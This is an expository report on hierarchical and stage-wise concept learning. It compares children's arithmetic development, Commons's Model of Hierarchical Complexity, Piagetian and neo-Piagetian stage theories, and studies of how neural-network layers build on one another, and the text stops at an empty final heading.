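# Hierarchical and stage-wise learning of concepts in children, brains and neural networks

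## What hierarchy and stages mean for learned concepts

Hierarchical learning means acquiring a complex ability by combining simpler ones, as a child combines words into sentences. Stage theories in developmental psychology, the best known of which is Jean Piaget's, add that the simpler abilities come first and that performance stays at one level, or stage, for a while before changing relatively abruptly to the next. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use much the same vocabulary for brains and for artificial neural networks, the trained computer models behind today's AI systems. "Hierarchy" can refer to the structure of a task, the order in which a learner masters its parts, or the mechanism that performs it, so evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

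### One child, three claims

A six-year-old girl can count and add but cannot yet multiply. To solve 4 + 3, she counts to four, counts to three, and then counts everything from one to seven. Some months later, she starts from four and continues "five, six, seven". *Materials count*, a study of the objects young children use to add, calls these strategies count-all and count-on. A year or two later, she also answers 3 × 4 correctly. One can now make three claims. The first is that the task has levels, since 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4 and each addition can be done by counting. The second is that she learned these levels in order. The third is that her mental process has the same levels, so that she multiplies by adding and adds by counting.

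The task has levels by definition. For whole numbers, m + n is the number reached by counting on n steps from m, and m × n is the sum of m copies of n. These definitions hold for a pocket calculator as much as for a child, so observing children can't confirm or refute them. But other definitions are possible. *Key understandings in mathematics learning* (Nunes, Bryant and Watson, 2009) traces children's first insights into multiplication to one-to-many correspondence (each table seats four children) and argues that schools should develop it alongside addition. *The development of the concept of multiplication* (Park and Nunes, 2001) contrasts the hypothesis that the concept of multiplication grows out of repeated addition with the hypothesis that repeated addition is only a way of calculating the answer. If the second is right, addition is related to multiplication but is not the level beneath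 it.

Finding the order in which concepts are learned requires observation. Mulligan and Mitchelmore (1997), in *Young Children's Intuitive Models of Multiplication and Division*, interviewed girls in Sydney four times over Grades 2 and 3, using the same 24 word problems each time; 70 girls began and 60 stayed to the end. Girls who solved the multiplication problems counted all the objects one by one, used repeated addition, or used multiplication proper, which meant knowing the product or deriving it from one they knew. Correct answers rose from 31% to 68%, and multiplication proper, rare in the first two interviews, was fairly common by the fourth. Girls solved a problem by a more primitive method than the one that had worked for them at the previous interview in only 3% of cases.

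This is good evidence of an order, but it doesn't show where the order comes from. The girls had lessons in addition before the first interview and in the times tables only between the third and fourth, so the school taught the skills in the same order that the study found, although some girls were multiplying before those lessons. A usual order also doesn't show that the earlier skill is necessary for the later one. In *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, Dowker (2023) describes a study of 80 four-year-olds that compared counting objects with understanding that the last number counted gives the size of the set. Scores on the two were correlated, but 22% of the proficient counters failed to use counting when a task called for a given number of objects, and 41% of the poor counters did use it.

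Learning concepts in a certain order does not mean learning them in stages, either. Some of the Sydney girls used three different methods within a single interview, and many went back to counting when the numbers got larger. In *Two Pathways to Multiplicative Thinking*, Ell, Irwin and McNaughton followed two children of about ten, Le and Lo, through a three-week unit on multiplication. Both moved from adding to multiplying. Lo settled on one method and dropped the rest, while Le kept her old method of repeated doubling and added new ones. The researchers interpret this as support for the psychologist Robert Siegler's view that strategies overlap like waves, with old ones persisting as new ones arrive.

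A child solving a multiplication problem may do no adding at all. *The Contribution of Numerical Magnitude Comparison and Phonological Processing to Individual Differences* (Schleepen, Van Mier and De Smedt, 2016) cites earlier work reporting that children solve 60–90% of single-digit multiplications by direct recall as early as the end of second grade. Adults in *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, reported recalling the answer to about 70% of multiplications, against 27% of subtractions. Recalling "three fours are twelve" involves no more addition than recalling a telephone number. The task still has levels, and the child may well have learned them in order, but the process of recalling the answer does not.

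Brain injuries offer a stricter test than self-report of whether people multiply by adding. If they do, a patient could lose multiplication and keep addition, but a patient who lost addition should lose multiplication too. Dowker lists three patients whose impairments were specific to simple addition, simple subtraction and simple multiplication respectively, and the patient with the addition deficit is evidence against a hierarchy. However, the separation in the brain is only partial. In *Single-digit arithmetic processing*, a study of patients with brain lesions, deficits in multiplication and in addition were associated with damage at different heights of one nerve-fibre tract, but both also involved a second tract. These patients were also adults, and their injuries don't show how they calculated as children.

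Lo's case suggests that the mechanism can change within weeks. At first he worked out 6 × 8 by doubling, adding 8 + 8 to get 16, then 16 + 16 to get 32, and so on. Two weeks later, Ell and colleagues report, he recalled 8 × 4 = 32 at once, a product he would once have built from additions. He could now use it as a step in solving 18 × 4, where he multiplied the ones, multiplied the tens and added the results. The review *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* describes the same development in addition, where children use remembered sums to break 8 + 6 into 8 + 2 and 10 + 4. Whether the mechanism has levels therefore depends on the person, the problem and when the person solves it.

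### Parts, kinds and chains

Even when it refers to the task, "level" has more than one sense. Herbert A. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a book, which divides into chapters, then sections, paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. This is a part-whole hierarchy, in which higher items consist of lower ones. In a category hierarchy, higher items include lower ones as kinds, as when a canary is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. The difference affects which level can be learned first. A child needs some words before she can make a sentence, but she can know birds in general before she can tell a canary from a finch.

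Two concepts can be related as part and whole without one being a kind of the other, and vice versa. A wheel is part of a car but not a kind of car, and scarlet is a kind of red but not a component of it.

A chain has order but no levels. Someone who recites the alphabet says the letters in sequence, but no letter is at a higher level than the others. Simon mentions nylon, whose molecules are long strings of identical units, as a system that does not look hierarchical, though he classes it as a limiting case of hierarchy. For learned behaviour, it is better to distinguish chains from hierarchies, because the same chain can occur alone or as part of something else. A child can recite "two, four, six, eight" as a rhyme. Susan, one of the girls Mulligan and Mitchelmore interviewed, counted in twos to find how many tables 16 children need at two to a table. After each number she named the table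 she had reached: 2 (one), 4 (two), 6 (three), up to 16 (eight). She had to keep the two chains in step to get the answer, but an observer who heard only the twos could not distinguish her counting from the rhyme.

### Why nested parts are common

Simon's paper is the classic statement of the general idea. He defines a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is itself a hierarchy, down to some lowest level treated as elementary. His definition does not require each level to give orders to the one below, as the everyday sense does. He admits that the choice of a lowest level is somewhat arbitrary, since one biologist may treat a cell as elementary while another starts from a protein molecule.

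To explain why such systems are so common, he tells a parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, but when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, Tempus finishes a watch he has started with probability (1 − p)^1000, and Hora finishes a unit with probability (1 − p)^10. At p = 0.01, Tempus's chance is about 44 in a million and Hora's is about nine in ten.

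Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An MIT list of questions on the paper credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is faulty, although the answer is off by only a factor of two. The expected number of parts a watchmaker must handle to add n in a row without an interruption is ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1)/p. This is about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for all 111 of Hora's units, so the ratio is about 2,000. Simon had counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but most of those attempts succeed and take ten.

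Either figure supports the point, and Simon himself warns against taking the number seriously for biological evolution. His example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, is closer to learning. Blind search would take about fifty billion billion trials on average, but if each dial clicks at the right setting, 500 are enough. The search is shorter because each click shows that a part is right before the whole is finished. A child learning addition gets similar signs, since she can practise it, use it and have it marked correct long before she multiplies. But the argument is about how fast a system forms. The finished system may no longer work through the parts it was built from, as Lo's instant 8 × 4 shows.

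Simon offers a different idea for finished systems, near-decomposability, which means that interactions within a part are much stronger than interactions between parts. He imagines a well-insulated building whose rooms have fairly good walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will reach about the same temperature in hours, while the rooms will take days to match one another. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over days the rooms do affect one another, but only through their average temperatures, so one temperature is enough to describe each room. An investigator can look for the parts of a brain or a network in the same way, by finding groups of components that affect each other strongly and the rest weakly, without first deciding what the parts ought to be.

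Simon cautions that people making any such search may overlook systems without this structure, because following every interaction in them would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. He thinks at least half of the hierarchy people find exists because evolution favors stable subassemblies, and he leaves open how much of the rest comes from the observer.

### Neural networks and their layers

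An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar ones, called units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. Units that work side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next.

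The weights usually start out random. During training, a program runs examples through the network and measures how far its outputs are from the right answers as a single number, called the error or loss. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. A graph of the loss during training is called the loss curve. On some tasks it has a plateau, where the loss barely falls, followed by a sudden drop. A plateau looks much like a stage, but the curve alone cannot show whether the network was learning simpler skills during it.

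To find out what a component does in a trained network, researchers remove or silence it and see what stops working. This is called ablation, and it does deliberately what injury did to Dowker's patients. In both cases, if a complex skill depends on a simpler one, losing the simpler one should disable the complex one too.

Later layers in a network can use what earlier layers have produced, but they may make little use of it, so the order of the layers doesn't guarantee a progression from simple concepts to complex ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running set of numbers that every later layer reads, so a layer can contribute a small correction and leave the rest as it was. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much layers build on one another in Llama 3.1 70B, an open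 model from Meta. On ten school mathematics problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. These changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but little when it was in the second half, although the model's predictions depended just as much on the layers in the second half. Those layers seem to refine the choice of the next word more or less independently of each other.

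If the model built up intermediate results layer by layer, harder problems should also use later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested 20 examples at each level of difficulty and found no such shift, either for mathematics problems or for questions that require chaining several facts. They then tried to predict the internal activity of a larger Qwen model from that of a smaller, separately trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model performed the same kinds of steps but spread them over more layers.

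These results come from few examples and two families of models, and they do not rule out that the first half of the network builds up concepts in stages. The pattern also does not hold for all layered networks, since small networks that the same team trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. A language model can also write its intermediate results out as text and read them back in, so its written solution can have levels whether or not its layers compute in stages.

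## Three conditions for a higher-order action

A written solution can have levels even when the process behind it has none, so it helps to define levels in a task before looking for them in a learner. The most explicit definition in stage theory comes from the Model of Hierarchical Complexity, which the psychologist Michael Commons and his colleagues have developed since the early 1980s. *Hierarchical Complexity of Tasks Shows the Existence of Developmental Stages* (Commons et al., 1998) responded to critics who had objected that the stages in existing theories were only ad hoc descriptions of how behaviour changes. It separated the complexity of a task from the way people come to perform it, and treated complexity as a logical property of the task, which an analyst can work out before anyone attempts it. *Presenting the Formal Theory of Hierarchical Complexity* (Commons and Pekker, 2008)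 set out axioms that give every task a whole number, its order of hierarchical complexity.

### Adding, multiplying and combining them

An action here is anything a system does in response to an input, from one neuron's response to a solved algebra problem. A higher-order action takes two or more simpler actions as its parts and arranges them. Commons (2007), in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, gives three conditions for this, which can be named as follows:

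- The definition condition: the definition of the higher-order action refers to actions at the next order down.
- The organisation condition: the higher-order action arranges or transforms what the lower-order actions produce.
- The non-arbitrariness condition: the arrangement matters, so other arrangements of the same parts do not do the task.

Commons finds the definition and organisation conditions in Piaget's theory too, and counts non-arbitrariness as his own group's addition.

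His example is 3 × (4 + 1). The parts are adding and multiplying, and what he calls the distributive act arranges them. One can add inside the brackets first, 4 + 1 = 5, and then multiply, 3 × 5 = 15, or multiply each number in the brackets by three, 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 1 = 3, and then add, 12 + 3 = 15. A child who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 3 × 4 = 12 and then 12 + 1 = 13. She adds and multiplies correctly but arranges the two steps wrongly.

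Multiplication on its own does not meet all three conditions. Commons, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*, accept that repeated addition defines multiplication, so it meets the definition condition. But one can add the three fours in 3 × 4 in any sequence, and they conclude that multiplication fails the other two conditions. They therefore put adding and multiplying at the same order. On this view, the levels from counting through adding to multiplying are levels of definition only.

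### How to count the orders

The order of an action A, written h(A), builds up from the bottom:

- If A is a simple action, h(A) = 1.
- If A is a chain, meaning that its parts give the same result in any sequence, h(A) is the highest order among the parts.
- If A is a coordination, meaning that its parts all have the same order k and their sequence matters, h(A) = k + 1.

The n parts of a task form a chain if carrying them out in any of the n! possible sequences gives the same outcome, and a coordination if only some of the sequences do the task. For 3 × (4 + 1), adding first gives the correct answer, 15, but multiplying first gives 13, so this is a coordination. Adding three fours is a chain, because the total is 12 in all six sequences. Arranging actions of different orders does not raise the order, even when the sequence matters.

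Commons and his colleagues put adding and multiplying at order 7, which makes 3 × (4 + 1) order 8. The rule for coordinations justifies the step from 7 to 8, but justifying the 7 requires counting orders from the bottom. *Development of Behavioral Stages in Animals* describes how to do this by following the coordinations down until only elementary actions remain. Each coordination has at least two parts, so an order-8 action must contain at least 2⁷ = 128 simple actions, counting repeats. Commons and his colleagues do not list these actions. For the 7, they cite their scoring manual, *Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System* (Commons, Miller and colleagues, 2005). The claim that one task is an order above another is therefore much better supported than the order number assigned to either.

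Hierarchical complexity differs from the amount of information in a task, which Commons calls horizontal complexity and counts in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether a penny landed heads. Reporting how a four-sided top landed takes two bits, since one can ask whether the number is even and then which of the two remaining numbers it is, and n questions distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Adding a column of fifty numbers involves far more information than 3 × (4 + 1), but it stays at order 7 because it is a chain of additions.

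A learner's stage follows from the order of the tasks. For a learner S and a set of tasks 𝒜, it is the highest order that S completes:

stage(S, 𝒜) = max{h(A) : A is in 𝒜 and S completes A}

A girl who can add and multiply but gets 13 for 3 × (4 + 1) is at stage 7 on these tasks. She may be at a different stage on problems about people or physical objects, which Commons regards as normal.

The table gives the orders as he numbered them in 2007, with examples mostly from his own descriptions.

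| Order | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculatory | Running a program that a person wrote |
| 1 | Sensory or motor | Moving a limb |
| 2 | Circular sensory-motor | Reaching, grabbing, babbling |
| 3 | Sensory-motor | Responding correctly to a class of things |
| 4 | Nominal | Using single words, including names of letters and numbers |
| 5 | Sentential | Chaining words, following short sequences of acts |
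| 6 | Preoperational | Telling a story, counting objects |
| 7 | Primary | Adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing |
| 8 | Concrete | Long division, 3 × (4 + 1) |
| 9 | Abstract | Forming variables, using "all", "some" and "none" |
| 10 | Formal | Solving an equation with one unknown |
| 11 | Systematic | Relating several variables at once |
| 12 | Metasystematic | Comparing whole systems |
| 13 | Paradigmatic | Fitting such comparisons into a new paradigm |
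| 14 | Cross-paradigmatic | Forming a new field from several paradigms |

Published counts of the orders differ. *Introduction to the model of hierarchical complexity and its relationship to postformal action* (2008) gives fifteen, as in the table. The 2014 paper adds a sixteenth at the top and states with great confidence that any orders still to be found are above it. But the version now on the website of the Dare Association, which publishes Commons's papers, runs from 0 to 16 and has a new order 1, for automatic responses to a single stimulus, like those of bacteria. This moves the orders above it up by one, so adding is now at order 8. The numbers below are the older ones, because the studies used them.

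### Problems with the definitions

Someone has to decide which outcome counts as doing the task before the sequences can be compared. In arithmetic the rules determine this in advance, so 13 is wrong whatever any child answers. Whether an arrangement is non-arbitrary then doesn't depend on the learner's success, as Commons intends when he separates task from performance. But one of his examples at order 8 is forming cliques, and there is no rule for which ways of combining social acts produce a proper clique. If scorers have to look at what successful people do, "non-arbitrary" comes to mean "successful" and can no longer explain why anyone succeeds. Commons's explanation that non-arbitrary arrangements can meet real-world requirements does not solve this problem.

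The comparison of sequences also counts reciting the alphabet as a coordination of the letter names, because only one sequence is correct, even though reciting is a chain in the everyday sense, with no levels. Commons seems to accept this, since his table has letter names at order 4 and short sequences at order 5. But the multiplication in 3 × (4 + 1) uses the 5 that the addition produced, while saying "C" doesn't use any result of saying "B". The organisation condition can capture this difference if it requires the whole to use what its parts produce. This report therefore uses "chain" in its everyday sense from here on, even when the sequence is fixed.

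A task can also be decomposed in more than one way. One can find 3 × (4 + 1) by adding 5 + 5 + 5, by counting fifteen objects or by remembering the answer. Under Commons's non-arbitrariness condition, the lower-order actions alone must not be able to accomplish what the higher-order action does. Yet he concedes that simple adding gives the same answer here, and replies that people who can do both show "a greater freedom of mental functioning". That may be true of people, but the order was supposed to depend only on the task.

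How we classify multiplication depends on which actions we treat as its parts. If the parts of 3 × 4 are three additions, their sequence doesn't matter. If the parts are adding four and keeping count of the fours, the child must alternate between them to know when to stop. Susan had to do something similar when she counted children in twos and tables in ones. With these parts, multiplying looks like a coordination, which would place it one order above them.

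In an experiment on telling letters apart, Commons and colleagues put the same task at order 3 for pigeons, to which letters are meaningless shapes, and at order 6 for people, who know them as symbols. Four trained scorers agreed on the ratings of this and similar tasks, so the method can be consistent. But if the order depends on what the letters mean to the viewer, analysing the task alone can't determine it. Outside commentary on the model is scarce, at least in education, but Learning Discourses, a website on theories of learning, questions whether the model's mathematical foundation fits with the claim that it is free of cultural and species bias.

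The reply to the worry about decomposition is mainly empirical. Any order between two existing ones would have to satisfy the same axioms, and the authors say they have tested more than 50 task sequences without finding one. This supports the sequence of orders as a whole, but it doesn't show that each person who solves an order-8 problem does so by coordinating order-7 actions.

Gaps between the orders of tasks do not imply jumps in a learner. Stage is a whole number because h is a whole number, so it can only change in steps, however smoothly the learner improves. Suppose a boy's share of correct answers on problems like 3 × (4 + 1) rises steadily from 0% to 100% over a year. In the 2007 version, one success is enough for a stage, so his recorded stage will jump once, on the day of his first correct answer. On yes-or-no questions, guessing would soon produce the jump too, since ten guesses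 include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time.

### Evidence from laundry problems

The orders could still correspond to real differences in difficulty. Commons and his colleagues test this with Rasch analysis, a statistical method that places tasks and people on one scale. If a person's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is δ, the estimated chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). The chance is 50% when θ and δ are equal and falls as the question gets harder. A 1997 study that Commons cites found a correlation of .92 between the order of tasks and performance on them.

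The 2014 study tested 113 adults aged 18 to 70, recruited through online mailing lists. They answered about a hundred questions on whether a stained cloth would come out clean, at five orders of complexity:

- At order 7, they saw what one ingredient had done to a stain and predicted what the same ingredient would do again.
- At order 8, there were four ingredients, but the earlier cases still contained the answer.
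- At order 9, they had to work out which of two ingredients made the difference.
- At order 10, they had to find the one that mattered among four, across six earlier cases.
- At order 11, the result depended on a combination of two ingredients, such as "this bleach and hot water" or "this detergent or that booster".

Difficulty correlated almost perfectly with order (r = .983), and no question of a higher order was easier than one of a lower order. The average gap between the hardest question of one order and the easiest of the next was 0.655 units, while neighbouring questions within an order were 0.03 to 0.08 units apart.

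The amount of information does not explain the result. From order 8 to order 9, the number of ingredients fell from four to two and the number of earlier cases from four to three, but the questions became considerably harder. Commons and colleagues also summarise an analysis of laundry, algebra and balance-beam problems, in which order was by far the best predictor of performance. The number of calculations explained only another 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points of the variation. This is good evidence that the model captures an aspect of difficulty that a count of steps misses, at least for problems that its developers wrote to fit it.

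The gaps are less impressive than they look. A gap of 0.655 means that someone with an even chance on the hardest question of one order has about a 34% chance on the easiest question of the next, which is a drop, but not a steep one. How large the gaps look beside the spacing between neighbouring questions also depends on the number of questions. With twenty or so at each order, neighbours will be close together even if the order covers a wide range, and the order-11 questions were spread over nearly two units. Writing more questions per order would make the gaps stand out more without changing anyone's ability.

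The study's chart of people and questions gives another reason for caution. The four largest clusters of participants fall in the four gaps, above every question of one order and below every question of the next. People at distinct stages would produce this pattern, since each would solve everything up to a certain order and little beyond it, but so would people who gave up. The questions ran from easy to hard, and the researchers counted blanks as wrong, so anyone who left after the order-7 questions would look like someone at stage 7. The largest cluster is just above those questions. All the participants had at least finished high school, and the order-8 questions still contained their own answers, so many of the people in this cluster had probably stopped rather than reached their limit.

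The paper also argues that the orders are equally spaced. Its tests found no significant departure from a straight line, which it acknowledges does not prove that the line is straight. Randomly moving the order numbers up or down made the fit detectably worse, at the 10% level, once the shifts reached a quarter of an order. The paper infers that moving up a stage is equally difficult wherever one starts. But the study tested each adult once, and the difficulty of a question for a group of adults isn't the difficulty of learning to answer it.

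For the same reason, the study can't show a jump in any learner. It describes a transition between stages in which a learner loses confidence in the old method, switches back and forth between it and another, and then combines parts of both more or less at random. The new combination first produces many false alarms, then too many misses, and finally works. This sounds more like gradual trial and error than a sudden change.

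### Four tests for any system

Two computer programs can have the same stage but work differently. Suppose both take three digits a, b and c and print a × (b + c), and both can also add or multiply two numbers on request. One, the calculating program, uses its adder to find b + c and its multiplier to multiply the sum by a. The other, the lookup program, has stored the answers for all 1,000 combinations of three digits. Only the calculating program does the task using parts that correspond to the parts of the task, but both print the same answers, so their scores on the task can't show this difference.

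To tell such systems apart, we have to turn each condition into a test of the mechanism. The tests below are this report's interpretation of the conditions, and Commons did not propose them. He defines the orders of tasks and deliberately avoids explaining behaviour by mental structures, so he is not committed to any claim about how a brain or network would do on them.

To test the definition condition, a researcher checks whether damaging the parts harms the whole while damaging the whole spares the parts. Disabling the adder stops the calculating program from solving 3 × (4 + 1), but removing only the instruction that connects the adder to the multiplier leaves it able to add and multiply. The lookup program fails the test because it still prints 15 without its adder. In a brain or a trained network, the researcher also needs to damage something else of similar size for comparison, because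 a large enough injury harms most abilities. A negative result may be misleading, since someone who can no longer add may solve the problem by counting.

Damage can show that the whole needs something, but not what it needs it for. Cutting the power supply stops both programs, but electricity isn't a part of multiplication. To test the organisation condition, the researcher therefore changes the output of one part, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the whole uses the new output. If the adder reports 6 instead of 5, the calculating program should print 3 × 6 = 18. This test is narrower than Commons's wording, which refers to organising actions rather than their outputs, but it excludes the alphabet. It's also stricter than finding the sum somewhere inside the system, because a program could work out b + c, store it and never use it.

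Under the non-arbitrariness condition, rearranging the parts should break the whole while each part still works. If the calculating program multiplies before it adds, it should print 13. The specific wrong answer matters because almost any system fails when scrambled badly enough, and random output would reveal little about how the parts were arranged. If the order of the parts in a chain doesn't matter, as with three fours, rearranging them should change nothing. The researcher must also decide beforehand what counts as success, for the same reason that the cliques were a problem.

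Order of acquisition needs a fourth test, because none of the three conditions involves time. Commons asserts that people must complete and practise less complex tasks before they can acquire more complex ones, but this is an additional claim about learners. The parts of the calculating program would pass the other three tests even if an engineer built it all at once and it learned nothing. The lookup program could store all its sums first, then its products and finally its answers to a × (b + c). It would then pass the test of order, even though its final answers used neither the stored sums nor the stored products.

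To run this test, a researcher sets a standard of success in advance and records when the same learner reaches it on the parts and on the whole. The scoring alone should produce some delay. Suppose that a child has probability p of adding correctly and the same probability of multiplying correctly, that her errors are independent, and that she always arranges the steps correctly. She then solves 3 × (4 + 1) with probability p². She reaches 80% on adding and multiplying when p = 0.8, but on the whole problem only when p is about 0.89, even though she already knew how to combine the steps. Teaching can also produce the expected order, as it may have for the Sydney girls. A more informative test is to withhold or delay practice on a part and see whether the whole is delayed too. If a learner masters the whole on schedule without the part, the part was not a prerequisite.

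## Piaget's stages and the theories that followed

Commons assigns people to stages by the tasks they complete. Jean Piaget meant something stronger. He thought that a child's thinking at each stage has a structure of its own, which explains what the child can and cannot do. He described four stages, with rough ages:

- Sensorimotor (birth to two): infants learn by acting on things, and discover that an object still exists when it is out of sight.
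- Preoperational (two to seven): children use words and mental images, but the way things look easily misleads them.
- Concrete operational (seven to eleven): children reason consistently about things they can see or handle. They understand conservation, which means that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes.
- Formal operational (from eleven or twelve): adolescents reason about possibilities and hypotheses.

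### Five criteria for a stage

Anyone can divide childhood into periods, so Piaget needed criteria to show that his divisions were not arbitrary. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) identifies five such criteria and argues that they fail to show this.

Most psychologists have treated a fixed sequence as the most important feature of stages. The abilities of one stage must come before those of the next in every culture, although the ages may differ. Piaget's example was geometry. Children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean ideas, such as distance, years earlier or later than children in Geneva, but he would speak of stages only if both groups had first grasped topological ideas, such as whether a line is closed.

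A later stage must also integrate the earlier one. Piaget's collaborator Bärbel Inhelder gave proportions as an example, since seeing that 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6 requires comparing two comparisons. This requirement is close to Commons's definition and organisation conditions, but Piaget and Inhelder applied it to structures in the child's mind, while Commons applies his conditions to tasks.

The third criterion is that a single structure underlies all the main abilities of a stage. Piaget used algebra to describe one such structure for the formal stage, which the snail problem illustrates. A snail crawls along a board while someone slides the board along a table. Four operations are possible: leave everything as it is (I), reverse the snail (N), reverse the board (R) or reverse both (C). Doing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the four. N followed by R is C, C followed by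 N is R, and any operation done twice is I. According to Piaget, younger children understand that the snail and the board can each undo their own movement, but only adolescents combine the two and see that the board can cancel out the snail's progress. Yet Brainerd quotes one of Piaget's own records, in which a boy not quite ten explained the problem in detail.

Brainerd's main objection is that children solve problems with the same structure at stages the theory doesn't predict. In a test of number conservation, the experimenter can spread out or squeeze together either of two rows of counters, which gives the same four operations. Children solve this problem years before adolescence. In a commentary published with Brainerd's article, Thomas Berndt replied that conservation doesn't require a child to use N and R together, because one is enough. Juan Pascual-Leone, another commentator, argued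 that any task solved at an earlier stage must have a simpler solution that needs only the earlier structures. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that the structure of a problem doesn't tell us how a child solves it. If a simpler solution is always available to explain early success, the theory needs a way to identify that solution without relying on the child's age.

The last two criteria are vaguer. Consolidation means each stage completes the abilities prepared in the previous stage and prepares those of the next. Equilibration means successive stages are states of balance, each more stable than the last. Brainerd takes equilibration to predict spurts of new abilities separated by quieter periods, and considers it the only one of the five criteria that could provide real evidence for stages.

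### How a child comes to conserve

A single task can illustrate Piaget's account of change. An experimenter fills two identical glasses with water to the same height, and a five-year-old girl agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter pours the water from one of them into a taller, narrower glass and asks again. The girl says the tall glass has more.

Piaget would call this assimilation, which means fitting new information into an existing way of thinking, even if that distorts the information. The girl judges amounts by height, so she notices that the water is higher and ignores that the glass is narrower. In accommodation, the way of thinking changes to fit the information. If the experimenter keeps choosing narrower glasses, the girl may start to pay attention to width and say that the thin glass has less, which is also wrong and conflicts with her first answer. Equilibration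 is the process that balances assimilation and accommodation. Any balance she reaches by judging one dimension at a time is temporary, because the conflicts recur, and eventually she has to reorganise her thinking.

*Developmental Transitions*, a book chapter on how children move from one state of knowledge to the next, explains that Piaget divided this reorganisation, called reflective abstraction, into two parts. Reflecting carries what happens at a lower level to a higher one, and reflection reorganises it there. The girl would begin to think about her comparisons of height and width as well as about the water. She would then connect the two comparisons and realise that the water has gained in height what it lost in width.

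The new judgement meets the organisation condition, since it uses the results of the two older ones. But a child can conserve without reasoning this way. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1992), in *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, list three strategies that Piaget accepted as genuine conservation. Compensation is the one just described. Inversion is the argument that one could pour the water back, and addition-subtraction is the argument that nobody has added or removed any. A child who uses addition-subtraction needs neither height nor width. Hiding the new glass behind a screen could test which of these two strategies a child uses. A child who depends on compensation should have trouble answering, while one who depends on addition-subtraction should still say that the amounts are equal. The same correct answer can therefore come from a mechanism with levels or from one without them.

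Critics have often called Piaget's mechanism hopelessly vague. *Developmental Transitions* tries to make it precise by comparing it with cascade-correlation, a method that adds units to a neural network during training. Assimilation corresponds to running an input through the network without changing any weights, and accommodation to adjusting the weights to reduce the error. When the error stops falling, the program adds a unit that receives the network's inputs and the outputs of the units added earlier. This step corresponds to reflective abstraction.

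The comparison shows that a well-defined procedure can do something like what Piaget described. Its inventors designed cascade-correlation for engineering, not to imitate Piaget, and according to the chapter, the comparison came only after earlier attempts had failed. However, the method stacks new units on top of old ones whatever the task, so the levels are built in. To show that the upper units build on the lower ones, a researcher would have to change a lower unit's output and check whether the upper units respond appropriately.

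### How much a child can keep in mind

The neo-Piagetians, who revised the theory from about 1970, kept the idea of levels but looked for a more measurable cause of progress. Pascual-Leone proposed that children can hold one piece of information in mind at about age three, and one more at a time every two years or so after that. On the water problem, the girl may be able to compare the heights and compare the widths, but not keep both results in mind long enough to connect them.

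The two theories explain differently why the parts come first. In Piaget's, the girl needs to build a new structure out of the old ones, while in Pascual-Leone's she may have all the parts and still fail because she can't hold them all in mind at once. If Pascual-Leone is right, more practice at comparing heights would help only if it made the comparison take up less of her mental capacity.

Robbie Case developed this last possibility. He argued that children can handle one piece of information at age three or four, two at four or five, three at seven or eight and four at nine or ten. As they practise a mental skill, it becomes automatic and frees more of their working memory (the information they can hold and use at once) for other things. He also linked the growth of capacity to changes in the brain's frontal lobes. *Developmental Transitions* objects that it's hard to see how children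 with such small capacities ever solve realistic problems.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as one piece. People remember letters better when they form familiar words, because each word becomes a single chunk. In a study by Michelene Chi, children who were expert chess players remembered positions they had briefly seen better than non-expert adults did, because the children knew more about chess. *Developmental Transitions* therefore questions whether anyone can test the claim that capacity itself grows. Faster processing is a rival explanation, since five-year-olds can take up to three times as long as fourteen-year-olds to perform the same mental operation. But older children could be faster either because their brains are more mature or because they have had more practice.

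Graeme Halford measured a task's difficulty by how many things a person has to relate in a single step, instead of counting pieces. "Larger than" relates two things, addition relates three numbers (3 + 4 = 7) and a proportion relates four. He estimated that children can typically manage two at about age two, three at about five and four at about eleven. His partial answer to the problem of chunks is that chunking saves room only when the task doesn't depend on the relation inside the chunk. Someone can treat distance divided by time as one thing, speed, but has to unpack it again to work out what happens to the speed when the time doubles.

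Kurt Fischer's skill theory describes an explicit hierarchy of skills but gives up the idea that a child is at one level in everything. A child first controls single actions or ideas, then relates two of them, then relates several in a system, and finally combines systems into a unit that starts the next round. The level she reaches depends on the subject and on how much support she gets, such as a demonstration beforehand. Fischer and his colleagues reported that spurts in development appear mainly when children are tested under the best conditions, so the same child could show jumps or gradual progress depending on how researchers test her.

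### Uneven abilities and mixed strategies

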